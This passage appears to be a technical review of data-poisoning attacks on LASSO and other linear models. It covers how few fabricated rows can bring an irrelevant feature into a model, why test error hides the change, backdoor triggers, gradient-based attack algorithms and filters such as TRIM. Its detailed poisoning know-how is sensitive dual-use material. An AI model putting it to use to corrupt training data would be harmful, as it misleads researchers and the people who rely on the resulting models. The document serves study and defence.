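Single-feature rows are simple, but an attacker might need fewer rows by also using the selected features. Ruling this out requires accounting for every way the added rows can change a residual correlation. In *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, a paper on selecting features without revealing any individual's data, Smith and Thakurta (2013) split the new residual correlation into its old value, the change caused by shifts in the selected coefficients, and the contribution of the added rows. Single-feature rows affect the correlation only through the last of these.

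Deng and colleagues use a similar argument to find the least poison that could work. They fit the poisoned data using only the features that the LASSO selected on the clean data, and define βⱼ as feature j's correlation with the residual over the clean rows alone, which includes the effect of any shift in the selected coefficients. A new feature j can enter the model only if the added rows contribute at least λ − |βⱼ| to its correlation with the residual.

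How much each row can supply depends on the limits on its values. Suppose the label is between −1 and 1, the absolute feature values in the row add up to at most 1, and no coefficient is larger than 1 in size. The model's prediction for the row is then between −1 and 1, and its error is at most 2 in size. If x′ⱼ is the value of feature j in an added row, the row contributes at most 2|x′ⱼ|. The attack can therefore work only if, for at least one unselected feature,

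2 Σ |x′ⱼ| ≥ λ − |βⱼ|

where the sum runs over the added rows. The attacker has to concentrate on a feature, because a row that divides its total of 1 among ten features can contribute only a little to each.

This bound does not rule out an attack with half as many rows, but the same limits give a tighter bound. If a row uses |x′ⱼ| of its total on feature j, at most 1 − |x′ⱼ| remains for the others. The error is then at most 2 − |x′ⱼ|, so the row contributes at most |x′ⱼ|(2 − |x′ⱼ|), which is never more than 1. The attacker therefore needs at least λ − |βⱼ| rows. A single-feature row contributes exactly 1, the maximum, so a different attack could use fewer rows only by shifting the selected coefficients so that |βⱼ| exceeds |αⱼ|. If feature j is uncorrelated with all the selected features, such shifts do not change its residual correlation, and no attack can use fewer rows than the single-feature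 attack. In the worked example, the minimum would then be 12 rows.

Deng and colleagues state the limit on row size in several ways, and the choice affects how many rows an attacker needs. If every entry can be anywhere between −1 and 1, with no limit on their total, an attacker can use the selected features to increase the model's error on an added row. Suppose the model has five selected features with coefficients of 0.5. It predicts −2.5 for a row with −1 for each of them, so a label of 1 makes the error 3.5. If feature j is also 1, the row contributes about 3.5 instead of 1, so the attacker needs four rows instead of 12.

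The number of rows needed to add an irrelevant feature grows more slowly than the dataset. Theoretical work usually makes λ proportional to the square root of the number of rows, because chance correlations grow at that rate. Quadrupling the worked example to 4,000 rows would double λ to 130 and the largest chance correlation to about 107, so the attacker would need 23 rows. That is less than 0.6 per cent of the clean rows, compared with 1.2 per cent before. Removing the relevant feature would take 1,870 rows, or 47 per cent. Large datasets therefore protect much better against attacks that remove a relevant feature than against attacks that add an irrelevant one.

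Smith and Thakurta prove a guarantee that grows at a similar rate. They assume, among other things, that the irrelevant features are not too correlated with the relevant ones and that the true coefficients are not too close to zero. If s of the p features are relevant, adding or removing k rows cannot change the support when n is large enough compared with s log p, s⁴k²/log p and ks^(3/2). For fixed s and p, the number of added or removed rows that the LASSO can withstand therefore grows at least as fast as the square root of n.

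Their value for λ is 4σ√(n log p), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In the worked example, this would be 166 instead of 65, and the attacker would need 113 rows instead of 12. However, the LASSO would miss relevant features with coefficients below about 0.17, compared with about 0.07 at λ = 65.

### Why feature values and labels need limits

Without limits on the values, counting rows means little. Suppose an added row has the value a for feature j, 0 elsewhere, and a label of ab. If the coefficient of feature j is θ, the squared error on this row is

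(ab − aθ)² = a²(b − θ)²

This equals the squared error on a² ordinary poison rows, so a single row with a feature value and label of 100 adds as much squared error as 10,000 ordinary poison rows.

The next table shows how many rows the attacker needs to add in the worked example if they can set the feature and the label to any value up to a limit.

| Limit on feature and label | Strongest chance correlation | Typical feature | Coefficient of 0.5 |
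|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 55 | 1,023 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 114 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deng and colleagues therefore limit the size of the added rows, and note that the learning algorithm could enforce the limit by clipping, which means replacing any value beyond the limit with the limit. But for normally distributed features with a standard deviation of 1, a limit of 1 would clip about a third of the clean values, while a limit of 3 would clip almost none. The more realistic limit of 3 would prevent the worst case, but the attacker could still bring in the strongest feature with only two rows.

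Standardising each column to a variance of 1 does not replace clipping. One huge value raises the column's standard deviation, but it can still be about √n standard deviations from the mean, or roughly 32 in the example. With a label of 2.1, that row alone contributes about 66 to the residual correlation, enough to bring any feature into the model.

Statisticians describe the same weakness with the breakdown point, the smallest share of rows that can make an estimate arbitrarily large when replaced with arbitrary values. Alfons, Croux and Gelper (2013) prove in *Sparse least trimmed squares regression for analyzing high-dimensional large data sets* that the LASSO's breakdown point is 1/n, so replacing one of the n rows is enough, even though the LASSO penalises large coefficients.

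Replacing the squared error with the absolute error stops a huge label from having a huge effect, but a huge feature value can still have one. This is because each row then pulls on a coefficient in proportion to its feature value, whatever the size of its error. Shin and Park (2026) point out in *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* that a single row with extreme feature values can break the absolute-error version of the LASSO.

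Alfons and colleagues instead fit the LASSO to the subset of rows that it fits best. They recommend using three quarters of the rows, which gives a breakdown point of about 25 per cent. This guarantees only that the coefficients stay finite when a smaller share of rows is corrupted. An irrelevant feature with a coefficient of 0.0006 does not count as a breakdown, so a high breakdown point does not rule out a feature-adding attack.

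Smith and Thakurta's method limits the size of feature values and labels. It divides every feature value by √log(ns), then rounds any result outside [−1, 1] to the nearer endpoint. It also rounds labels outside [−s, s] to the nearer endpoint. Dividing first makes the rounding unlikely to affect the relevant features, but the method's guarantee then requires about log n times as many rows.

Recent work on poisoning still uses such limits. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) scales every feature to between 0 and 1, keeps the poison within the same range and clips the test data to it. It uses only numeric features, and in one dataset it also removes columns such as store identifiers, because a value halfway between two stores has no meaning. Single-feature rows have a similar problem. In a centred column that records whether a patient smokes,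 a zero would stand for the group's average, which no real patient's record could contain. The drug company would have to invent both smokers and non-smokers, in about the same proportions as the real patients, so that their effects on that column roughly cancel.

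## Why test accuracy does not reveal the failure

In the worked example, 12 added rows bring an irrelevant feature into the model with a coefficient of 0.0006. Testing the model on clean data will not reveal this, because an irrelevant feature adds to the squared error in proportion to the square of its coefficient, which here is about 0.00000036.

### Where a linear model's error comes from

Suppose the true label is Σⱼ θ\*ⱼxⱼ plus noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of σ². The features are independent of one another and of the noise, with means of 0 and variances vⱼ. The model has coefficients θⱼ and an intercept b, a constant it adds to every prediction, which ought to be zero. Its error on a new clean example is the noise, minus b, minus Σⱼ (θⱼ − θ\*ⱼ)xⱼ. When we square this and take the average, the products of different terms average to zero, which leaves

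expected squared error = σ² + b² + Σ (θⱼ − θ\*ⱼ)²vⱼ over the relevant features + Σ θⱼ²vⱼ over the irrelevant features

In the worked example, the noise variance is 0.25 and every feature has a variance of 1. Even a perfect model would have an expected squared error of 0.25 on test data. A coefficient of 0.0006 on an irrelevant feature adds about 0.00000035 to that error, while a coefficient of 0.5 would double it. The LASSO's own shrinkage moves each relevant coefficient 0.065 towards zero, which adds 0.0042 per relevant feature, about 12,000 times as much as the 12 poisoned rows add through the irrelevant feature.

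A finite test set also measures the error imprecisely. If the noise is normal, the standard error of the measured squared error is about 0.35 divided by the square root of the number of test rows. The last column of the table shows roughly how many test rows are needed for the added error to be twice this standard error. This calculation assumes that the analyst knows what the error should have been, which is rarely true.

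| Added rows | Coefficient | Added squared error | Test rows needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.0006 | 0.00000035 | 4 trillion |
| 50 | 0.037 | 0.0014 | 270,000 |
| 100 | 0.081 | 0.0065 | 12,000 |
| 250 | 0.191 | 0.036 | 380 |
| 1,023 | 0.500 | 0.25 | 8 |

The training error is misleading because it falls when the irrelevant feature is added. *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning* (Granziol and Flynn, 2025) gives the standard result that adding a column to a least-squares fit reduces the total squared error on the training set by α²/t, where α is the column's residual correlation and t is the sum of squares of the part of the column that the other features do not predict. If the analyst refits the model by least squares after the 12 rows have brought the feature in, α is 65.6 and t is about 1,012, so the total falls by about 4.3, or 1.6 per cent. On clean test data, the refitted coefficient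 of 0.065 raises the error by 1.7 per cent.

Classification accuracy is even less sensitive. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of a score, and the true label is the sign of that score plus noise of the same typical size. If the score and noise are both normally distributed, the classifier is right 75 per cent of the time. Adding an irrelevant feature that contributes a tenth as much as the score changes 3.2 per cent of the predictions, but accuracy falls only from 75.0 to 74.8 per cent. Most of the changed predictions are for cases where the two labels were almost equally likely, so nearly half of the changes correct an error.

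Test error reveals least when the irrelevant feature is correlated with a relevant one, because the errors in their coefficients partly cancel. Suppose gene A has a true coefficient of 0.5 and gene B is irrelevant. A model that assigns a coefficient of 0.5 to B and 0 to A would have an error of 0.75 if the genes were independent, 0.30 if their correlation were 0.9, and 0.255 if it were 0.99.

The error can also rise while the support stays the same. An intercept of 0.5 doubles the error of an otherwise perfect model. An attacker could produce this intercept by adding 1,000 rows in which every feature is 0 and the label is 1, which moves the average label from 0 to 0.5. These rows add nothing to the correlations between the features and the residuals, because their features are all zero. The new intercept subtracts a constant from every clean residual, but this does not change the correlations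 either, because each feature column sums to zero. The LASSO therefore selects the same features with the same coefficients.

### Features that are absent from clean data

If an irrelevant feature varies in clean data, giving it any nonzero weight θⱼ contributes the term θⱼ²vⱼ to the prediction error, where vⱼ is the feature's variance. A backdoor trigger may be a feature that is always zero in clean data. Its variance is then zero, so even a large weight adds no error on the test set until somebody presents the trigger.

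An attacker also needs fewer rows to give a trigger a large coefficient. In the worked example, the attacker needs 1,023 rows to give the strongest irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.5, because that feature varies in 1,000 clean rows without affecting the label, which pulls its coefficient toward zero. A trigger does not vary in the clean rows, so with k single-feature rows its LASSO coefficient is (k − 65)/k, which reaches 0.5 at 130 rows.

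Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, analyse this failure in linear classifiers. They assume the clean data occupy only some of the dimensions available to the model. The attacker takes examples of one class, adds a fixed vector in an unused direction and gives them the label of the other class. A classifier can put weight on that direction without changing any clean prediction, so it can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples perfectly. Manoj and Blum prove that, with enough examples of both kinds, a classifier that fits the whole training set will, with high probability, be accurate on clean data and wrong on most examples that carry the vector. The number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the clean dataset, so they can be a tiny share of it. If the model has enough spare dimensions, the attacker does not need to know which ones the data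 use, because a random vector lies mostly in the unused ones.

Memorization capacity measures how vulnerable a model is to backdoor attacks. It is the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs that the model could label in any way while still agreeing with the true classifier on clean data. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) restates the main result, that a backdoor attack exists if this capacity is above zero for inputs carrying the attacker's possible triggers, and cannot succeed if it is zero.

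Training error can sometimes reveal a trigger that test error does not. Suppose a classifier with a weight vector of length at most 1/γ can give every clean example a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. If the trigger has length at most γ, it can change a score by at most 1. Fitting a poisoned example would require a change of at least 2, from −1 or below to 1 or above. Manoj and Blum prove that with enough poisoned examples, no classifier within the length limit can fit the training set with the required margin. Training error is a useful warning only if the analyst knows that the clean data could have been fit perfectly and that the trigger is small.

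In an experiment by Granziol and Flynn, a model that used the trigger was slightly more accurate on clean data than one that did not. They applied linear regression to handwritten digits, some of which carried a trigger pixel and a false label. Including a coefficient for the pixel raised accuracy from 77.52 to 86.61 per cent on the poisoned training set and from 85.50 to 85.96 per cent on clean test digits. A likely reason is that, without this coefficient, the model has to distort its other coefficients to fit the false labels.

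### Harms that accuracy misses

The drug company wants a false scientific finding, and a coefficient of 0.0006 is enough to put its factor on the list of selected features. Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, notes that when the goal is to discover knowledge, experts will try to explain why the selected features matter. They may then spend money following them up. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, report that biomedical researchers treat unstable selections as probable artefacts of the data, not worth further resources. Test error does not help researchers decide whether to pursue the false factor, because the model predicts equally well with or without it.

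An attacker may instead want a way to change the model's predictions after training. About 124 added rows give the strongest irrelevant feature a coefficient of 0.1, which adds 0.01, or 4 per cent, to the error. If the attacker can then raise that feature by ten standard deviations in his own record, the prediction for that record rises by 1, which is twice the standard deviation of the noise. The added error on clean data depends on the square of the coefficient, whereas the change in the prediction depends on the coefficient itself, so a small coefficient can be easy to hide and still useful to the attacker. The same applies to the easily changed file features that Xiao and colleagues warn about in malware detection. If the model clips features at three standard deviations, however, the attacker can raise the prediction for an average record by only 0.3.

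The model can also fail without further action by the attacker if the irrelevant feature's distribution changes. If the feature's mean moves from 0 to μ and its variance becomes v, its contribution to the squared error becomes θ²(v + μ²). Suppose a second hospital adopts the model with the coefficient of 0.1, and its equipment gives readings for that factor that are five standard deviations higher, with the same variance. The factor's contribution rises from 0.01 to 0.01 × (1 + 25) = 0.26, so the total error rises from 0.26 to 0.51, and predictions are 0.5 too high on average. A model without the factor would still have an error of 0.25. Test data from the first hospital cannot reveal this increase because they do not include the shifted readings.

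If the second hospital centres its own readings before using the model, the change in the mean does no harm, but a change in the spread still does. Readings with three times the standard deviation would make the contribution 0.09.

Research on distribution shift studies the same kind of failure, usually without an attacker. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes that only a few studies have treated backdoor poisoning as a problem of spurious correlation. It suggests adapting methods that look for features whose relation to the label holds across environments, such as different hospitals. These methods would need data in which the poisoned feature's relation to the label differs between environments, and they would not have it if the trigger were absent from all the clean data.

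### Measuring the selection itself

Held-out error measures how well the model predicts, so a study of feature-adding attacks also needs other measures. The most direct is the number of falsely selected features, those whose true coefficients are zero. Researchers can count these in synthetic data, where they choose the true coefficients, but in real data they can usually only compare the features selected with and without the poison.

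Kuncheva's stability index measures how similar two lists of selected features are. If each list contains m of the p available features and they have r features in common, the index is

I = (r − m²/p) / (m − m²/p) = (rp − m²) / (m(p − m))

Two random lists of this length share m²/p features on average, so the numerator is the overlap beyond chance and the denominator is the largest value the numerator could have. The index is 1 for identical lists and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is negative when the lists overlap less than expected by chance, and reaches −1 only if each list contains half of the features and the two lists share none.

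Xiao and colleagues used the index to compare lists of 30 features, out of 114, that a malware detector selected with and without poisoning. Two random lists of that size would share 30²/114, or about 7.9, features on average. An overlap of 8 therefore gives an index close to 0, and an overlap of 20 gives (20 × 114 − 900)/(30 × 84) = 0.55.

The correction for chance matters most for long lists. Two random lists of 100 features out of 114 would share about 88. A common uncorrected measure divides the number of shared features by the number that appear on at least one list, which would give 0.78 even though the lists are unrelated.

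Kuncheva designed the index for repeated runs of a selection procedure on different random splits of the same data, averaging it over all pairs of runs. It is less suitable for detecting a targeted attack. If poisoning replaces one feature in a list of 30 with the drug company's factor, the overlap is 29 and the index is still 0.95. An index of zero shows only that the list has changed as much as a random choice would change it. Xiao and colleagues interpret a fall to zero as a sign that the attacker can almost arbitrarily control the selection, but to show control, an attacker would have to name the features in advance and get them selected.

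Kuncheva's index also requires lists of equal length, but the LASSO selects however many features pass its threshold. Nogueira and colleagues examined 15 stability measures and found that none had all five properties they considered desirable. Their own measure allows lists of different lengths and gives the same value as Kuncheva's when the lengths are equal. It calculates how much the selection of each feature varies from list to list, divides the average by the value expected if lists of those lengths were random, and subtracts the result from 1. On the scale they adopt, values below 0.40 are poor and those above 0.75 are excellent.

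The next table gives these measures for the worked example, which has five relevant features and 1,000 irrelevant ones. The calculations omit the errors in the relevant coefficients and use Nogueira and colleagues' measure to compare the supports with and without the attack. The last column shows how much the prediction changes when the attacked feature increases by 1 and the others stay fixed.

| Attack | Clean test error | False features | Stability | Change in prediction |
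|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 rows for the strongest irrelevant feature | 0.25 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.0006 |
| 1,023 rows for the same feature | 0.50 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 130 rows for a trigger absent from clean data | 0.25 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 rows that shift the intercept | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | no feature attacked |

The results of all three feature-adding attacks would count as excellent stability. The number of false features distinguishes these attacks from the intercept attack, but does not measure how much the model uses a false feature. The analyst can measure that only by changing the feature, and has to know or guess which feature to change.

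### Attacks without a simple success rate

Researchers usually report a backdoor's success rate, which is the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model gives the attacker's chosen label. Some guarantees of detection depend on this rate. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that effective poisoning of a dataset is statistically detectable. They recommend a specialised test partly because many attacks don't change a model's validation performance (its results on held-out data during development).

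Their test builds on conformal prediction, which uses past examples to build a prediction set that contains the next example with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. This works if the examples are exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint distribution. If two datasets are independent, the probability that both prediction sets contain their next example is at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. A lower probability is evidence that the assumptions are false, and the researchers prove that an effective trigger attack must violate them in a detectable way.

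The proof covers triggers in classification data. Esfandiari and colleagues acknowledge that attacks which add examples to create spurious correlations "do not come with a straightforward notion of success rate". They think their framework can still detect such attacks, but they leave defining a success rate for a specific feature to future work. For the LASSO, one candidate is the share of training sets on which the chosen feature gets a nonzero coefficient. This would suit the drug company, but it would count a coefficient of 0.0006 as a complete success. For a classifier, the share of predictions that change when only that feature changes would better match the goal of an attacker who can control the feature.

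Poisoning can also leave validation results nearly normal without making the model depend on any particular feature. In *Deferred Poisoning* (2026), He, Tian and colleagues make a model fragile through tiny changes to its training images. They choose changes that keep the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) low at each image but make it curve steeply nearby. A small disturbance, such as ordinary camera noise, can then raise the loss sharply.

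On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, the attack reduced one network's accuracy only from 74 to 73 per cent and left another's at 72 per cent. For the second network, the smallest disturbance that changed its answer fell from 0.28 to 0.09 per cent of the size of the image. The attack was easier to notice on CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, where it reduced a network's accuracy from 89 to 75 per cent. Five backdoor attacks on the same network left its accuracy at 83 to 87 per cent. When the researchers added random noise to the test images, the clean network's accuracy was 80 per cent and the poisoned one's was 45 per cent.

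This attack aims to make a network fragile, not dependent on irrelevant features. It uses no trigger or chosen pixel, and the network could become fragile while relying only on pixels that show the object. In a linear model, the two problems are closely related, because the curvature of the squared error along feature j is proportional to θⱼ². Granziol and Flynn therefore propose looking for poison in the curvature of the loss with respect to the inputs. In their logistic regression on handwritten digits, a backdoor raised this curvature substantially but barely changed the curvature with respect to the model's weights. Such a test would detect a large coefficient on a trigger but not the drug company's coefficient of 0.0006.

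## Attacks computed by optimisation, and filters against them

An attacker who only wants to bring one feature into a LASSO model can work out the added rows by hand. Other goals, such as causing as much error as possible or changing several coefficients at once, have no such simple method, so attackers use a computer to search for effective poisoned rows. The search has to account for how the model is refitted, because changing one row changes the whole fitted model.

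### A problem inside a problem

Researchers treat this as a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation problem. *Manipulating Machine Learning* gives a general form:

choose the poison P to maximise W(θ̂), where θ̂ minimises the training loss on the clean data and P together

Here W measures how well the attack has met its goal, and θ̂ is the list of fitted coefficients. For an indiscriminate attack, W is the model's error on clean data. For the drug company, it could be the size of one coefficient. The attacker controls only P, and the learner then computes θ̂ by refitting.

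An attacker cannot try every possible P, since adding 75 rows with 114 features each means choosing 8,550 feature values. The usual method is to start with an arbitrary poison and improve it in small steps using the gradient, which is the list of rates at which W changes with each number in the poison. Calculating each rate requires knowing how fast W changes with the coefficients and how fast the coefficients change with the poison. The first is usually easy to calculate. The second is harder because the learner finds the coefficients by minimising a loss, and there is generally no formula for the result.

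The learner's optimality conditions provide a way around this. Take a LASSO model with one feature and a positive coefficient, and add a row with feature value x and label y. With c and s again standing for the clean data's Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ and Σᵢ xᵢ², the fitted coefficient must satisfy

(s + x²)θ − (c + xy) + λ = 0

If the attacker changes x slightly, the learner refits and the condition holds again at the new coefficient. The left side therefore stays at zero, and so its derivative with respect to x is zero too:

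(s + x²) dθ/dx + 2xθ − y = 0, which gives dθ/dx = (y − 2xθ)/(s + x²)

The same argument for the label gives dθ/dy = x/(s + x²). With s = 100, c = 30, λ = 20 and an added row where x and y are both 1, the coefficient is 0.109. It rises by about 0.0077 per unit of x and 0.0099 per unit of y, so an attacker who wants a larger coefficient should increase both. With many features, each coefficient has its own condition, and the attacker gets all the derivatives by solving a set of linear equations.

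This fails for features that the LASSO has left out. If c were 15 instead of 30, the coefficient would be zero and would stay zero after any small change to the row, so its derivative would be zero in every direction. *Implicit differentiation of Lasso-type models for hyperparameter optimization* (2020) uses this to save time when choosing λ, since the coefficients' derivatives depend only on the features in the support. But it is an obstacle for a feature-adding attack. In the example with 1,000 clean rows, the strongest irrelevant feature has a residual correlation of 53.6 and needs 65 to enter the support. The exact gradient of its coefficient is zero at the start, so the attacker can't use it to pick that feature over any other.

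### Poisoning a detector of malicious PDF files

Xiao and colleagues were the first to compute attacks of this kind against the LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net. Their attacker maximises the average squared error on the clean data plus the learner's penalty term. The attacker adds examples with fixed labels and adjusts only their feature values.

1. Start with a set of attack points. The usual choice is to copy random training examples and flip their labels.
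2. Retrain the model on the clean data and all the current attack points.
3. Calculate the gradient for one attack point and move the point in that direction. Clip any feature value that leaves the permitted range, and shorten the step until the objective improves by enough.
4. Do the same for each of the other attack points, retraining every time.
5. Go through all the points again until a complete pass barely changes the objective.

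The algorithm returns to earlier points, so it can correct choices that looked good when there were fewer points. If features can take only certain values, the attacker instead tries changing the few features with the largest gradients and keeps the best change.

For the LASSO, the published equations are only approximate because they treat the slope of the penalty as constant for every feature. This is correct for a feature in the support, whose coefficient adjusts while its residual correlation stays at λ or −λ, but not for an unselected feature, whose coefficient stays at zero while its residual correlation changes. The approximation may help the attacker, since it gives unselected features a non-zero gradient.

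The test used 5,993 malicious PDF files and 5,951 harmless ones. Each feature was the number of times a file contained a particular keyword, where keywords mark the kinds of object in a PDF, such as embedded code. The researchers took 114 keywords from the first 1,000 files. From the rest, they drew five random pairs of training and test sets, with 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing. They capped each count at 20 so that an attacker could not gain arbitrary influence over the model by repeating a keyword, and then divided the count by 20.

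The LASSO misclassified about 2 per cent of test files with no poison, and about 20 per cent with 75 added files, which made up 20 per cent of the poisoned training set. Ridge regression and the elastic net did slightly better. Copying random files and flipping their labels, without optimisation, did much less damage. Computing the poison from a separate sample of files worked about as well as using the real training set.

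The selected features changed with much less poison than the error did. With less than 5 per cent poison, or no more than 15 added files, the LASSO's 30 highest-weighted keywords overlapped with the original 30 about as much as a random choice would, according to Kuncheva's index. The elastic net's list also deteriorated quickly. Ridge regression's list was more stable, perhaps because it spreads weight over more features.

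This is strong evidence that a little poison can ruin a list of selected features, but the wrong features were partly a by-product. The attack does not target particular keywords. It maximises error and, through the penalty term, the size of the coefficients, and making the model select bad features is one way to increase both. Xiao and colleagues also did not check whether the newly selected keywords were irrelevant, and some may have been informative substitutes for the originals.

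Later attacks used the same approach but caused more error by optimising the labels too, which is possible in regression because labels can take any value in a range. *Manipulating Machine Learning* compared the two versions on house prices scaled to between 0 and 1. With 20 per cent poison, an adaptation of Xiao and colleagues' attack gave the LASSO a mean squared error of 0.054 on test data. Optimising the labels as well, and measuring the attacker's progress on separate validation data, raised the error to 0.369. The paper measured the attacks' test error and running time, but did not report which features the LASSO selected.

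### Moving chosen coefficients and holding the rest still

Li and colleagues designed their attack to promote or suppress particular coefficients, so they cannot avoid the zero-gradient problem. They solve it by replacing the LASSO with a smooth approximation.

First they give each coefficient θⱼ a companion variable uⱼ and require θⱼ to lie between −uⱼ and uⱼ. The learner's problem becomes minimising the squared error plus 2λ Σⱼ uⱼ. This has the same solution as the LASSO, because at the minimum each uⱼ shrinks until it equals |θⱼ|. The penalty no longer has a kink, but the problem now has inequality constraints. They replace the constraints with one more penalty:

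−(1/t) Σⱼ log(uⱼ² − θⱼ²)

This term grows without limit as θⱼ approaches uⱼ or −uⱼ, so the solution stays strictly between them. As t increases, the solution approaches that of the LASSO, but for any finite t the coefficients change smoothly with the data and every feature has a usable gradient.

In the example with 1,000 clean rows, setting t = 100 gives the strongest irrelevant feature a coefficient of about 0.0004 instead of zero. Raising that feature's residual correlation increases its coefficient about 1/30 as fast as for a selected feature. For a typical irrelevant feature, the rate is about 1/400 of that for a selected feature. Among irrelevant features, the smoothed gradient is therefore largest for those closest to entering the model, which are the easiest to add.

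The rest of the attack resembles Xiao and colleagues' algorithm. The attacker solves the smoothed problem, calculates the gradients, changes the data, and scales the changes down if their total size exceeds a budget.

The first test used synthetic data with 30 rows and 50 features, ten of which had non-zero true coefficients. The researchers picked one coefficient at random to promote and another to suppress, and altered only the labels. They limited the square root of the sum of squared changes to 5. Both coefficients moved as intended and the rest hardly changed. The limit was generous, since the noise in the labels measured about 1.7 on the same scale and the labels themselves about 17.

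When a stricter budget limited the sum of the absolute changes to 5, altering the feature values worked better than altering the labels. The attacker's objective, for which lower is better, was 0.0095 for labels alone, −0.097 for features alone, and −0.229 for both with a budget of 5 each. In the last case, the promoted coefficient must have reached at least 0.68, since only that coefficient can make the objective negative.

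The second test used 60 samples of gasoline. The features were each sample's spectral measurements at 401 wavelengths, and the label was its octane rating. The researchers trained the LASSO on 48 samples and tested it on the other 12. The attack aimed to suppress two important wavelengths, keep two others unchanged and promote all the rest. It suppressed the first two, and two wavelengths whose coefficients had been zero became prominent. On the test samples, R² (the share of the labels' variance that the model accounts for) fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

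Measuring test error would easily reveal the attack on the gasoline data, because the unexplained share of the variance rose from 2 to 31 per cent. The attack was also less targeted than the drug company's would have to be. The attacker was willing to promote almost any wavelength, so the two that entered the model may have been the easiest to promote. Nearby wavelengths are highly correlated, and the experiment does not show whether the new ones were irrelevant or were only poorer substitutes for the old ones.

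In two further tests, the attack did promote features chosen in advance. These tests used versions of the LASSO that penalise coefficients in groups, so that related features tend to enter or leave the model together.

In one simulation, an array of 30 sensors located four signal sources among 50 possible directions. By changing only the sensor readings, the attack hid a real source and created a false one in a direction the researchers had chosen. The attack could change each reading by up to 1.5, which is 15 times the standard deviation of the simulated noise (0.1), although the researchers argue that the altered readings look like ordinary noise.

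In the other, the model predicted temperatures in Brazil from six climate measurements at each of 403 places in the ocean. The attack reduced the model's reliance on the most important place, just off the Brazilian coast, and increased its reliance on another. R² on the test data fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Anyone who used the coefficients to explain Brazil's climate would have been misled about which part of the ocean mattered most.

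All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the model and the entire dataset and can edit existing records. The drug company can do neither if it only contributes fabricated patient records. A companion paper, *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression* (Li, Lai and Cui, 2020), comes closer to the company's situation. It gives a closed-form solution for the single added row that changes one chosen coefficient the most, and a numerical method for keeping the others nearly unchanged. However, it covers ordinary linear regression, which does not select features.

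The company could also choose a target model and look for the smallest change to the training data that makes the learner produce it. Mei and Zhu proposed this approach in 2015, according to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*. The company's target would be the clean model with one extra factor. Li and colleagues point out that Mei and Zhu's method needs smooth optimality conditions, which the LASSO does not have.

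### How close these attacks are to the worst case

An attacker who follows a gradient ends at a set of poisoned rows that no small change would make more damaging, although a completely different set might do more damage. The attacker's problem has many such local optima because the poisoned feature values are multiplied by the model's coefficients in the optimality conditions.

*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* measures how much stronger the attacks could be. Its attacker adds rows with fixed labels, half for each class, and chooses their features to maximise the model's loss on the clean training data. The researchers ran a gradient-based solver from five random starting points on each of five splits of eight datasets. The table shows the average drop in test accuracy, in percentage points, with the number of added rows given as a share of the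 clean training set.

| What the model predicts | Loss with 5% added | Loss with 20% added |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a breast biopsy shows cancer | 1.4 | 9.9 |
| Type of glass fragment | 1.5 | 17.1 |
| Type of radar return | 2.7 | 9.9 |
| Brand of orange juice bought | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| Whether a banknote is forged | 13.2 | 28.7 |
| Type of college | 14.4 | 18.5 |
| Whether an email is spam | 26.0 | 26.7 |
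| Direction of the stock market | 1.2 | 0.3 |

The stock market model looks robust only because it was right 51 per cent of the time before the attack, so it had little accuracy to lose. The spam filter lost nearly all of its useful accuracy at the lowest level of poisoning. Each attack took less than a second to compute on average, except on the spam data.

The researchers then tried to find the strongest possible attack on each dataset. They rewrote the problem so that its only difficult part was the products of unknowns, and a solver could then calculate an upper limit on the loss that any attack could cause. In 128 runs of an hour each, the solver never proved an attack optimal. With the new formulation, the upper limits were between 4 and 78 per cent above the best attacks found. An attacker can therefore cause the accuracy losses in the table, and a better search might find attacks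 that cause larger ones. The single-feature attack on the LASSO is unusual because a short argument is enough to prove the minimum number of rows it needs when the feature is uncorrelated with the selected ones.

Two other papers extend the range of problems attackers can solve. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) represents a category such as smoker or non-smoker as a choice of exactly one option, so the poison never contains a value halfway between two categories. Its attacks increased test error more than an earlier method did on every dataset tested, but they rely on heuristics and may not be the strongest possible. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (Solla and Royset, 2026) gives a general method for two-level problems in which the learner's loss has kinks. Like Li and colleagues, Solla and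 Royset smooth the learner's problem. They also prove that under certain conditions the solutions approach points where no small change improves the original objective. Their method covers the L1 penalty, so it could replace the smoothing in attacks on the LASSO.

The logistic regression paper and the one on categorical features both attack models with a squared penalty, which does not select features. The logistic regression paper reports the loss, the accuracy and a correlation between predicted and true classes, but not how the coefficients changed.

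### Filters that drop badly fitting rows

The simplest defence is to remove the poisoned rows before fitting the model. *Manipulating Machine Learning* introduced a filter called TRIM in 2018, which became a standard point of comparison. TRIM fits the model to the rows that it fits best, much like the sparse least trimmed squares of Alfons and colleagues. Suppose the dataset has N rows and the analyst believes that n of them are clean. TRIM first fits the model to n rows chosen at random. It then calculates the model's error on all N rows and refits the model to the n rows with the smallest errors. It repeats these two steps until the loss stops falling, which took at most a few dozen rounds in the paper's experiments.

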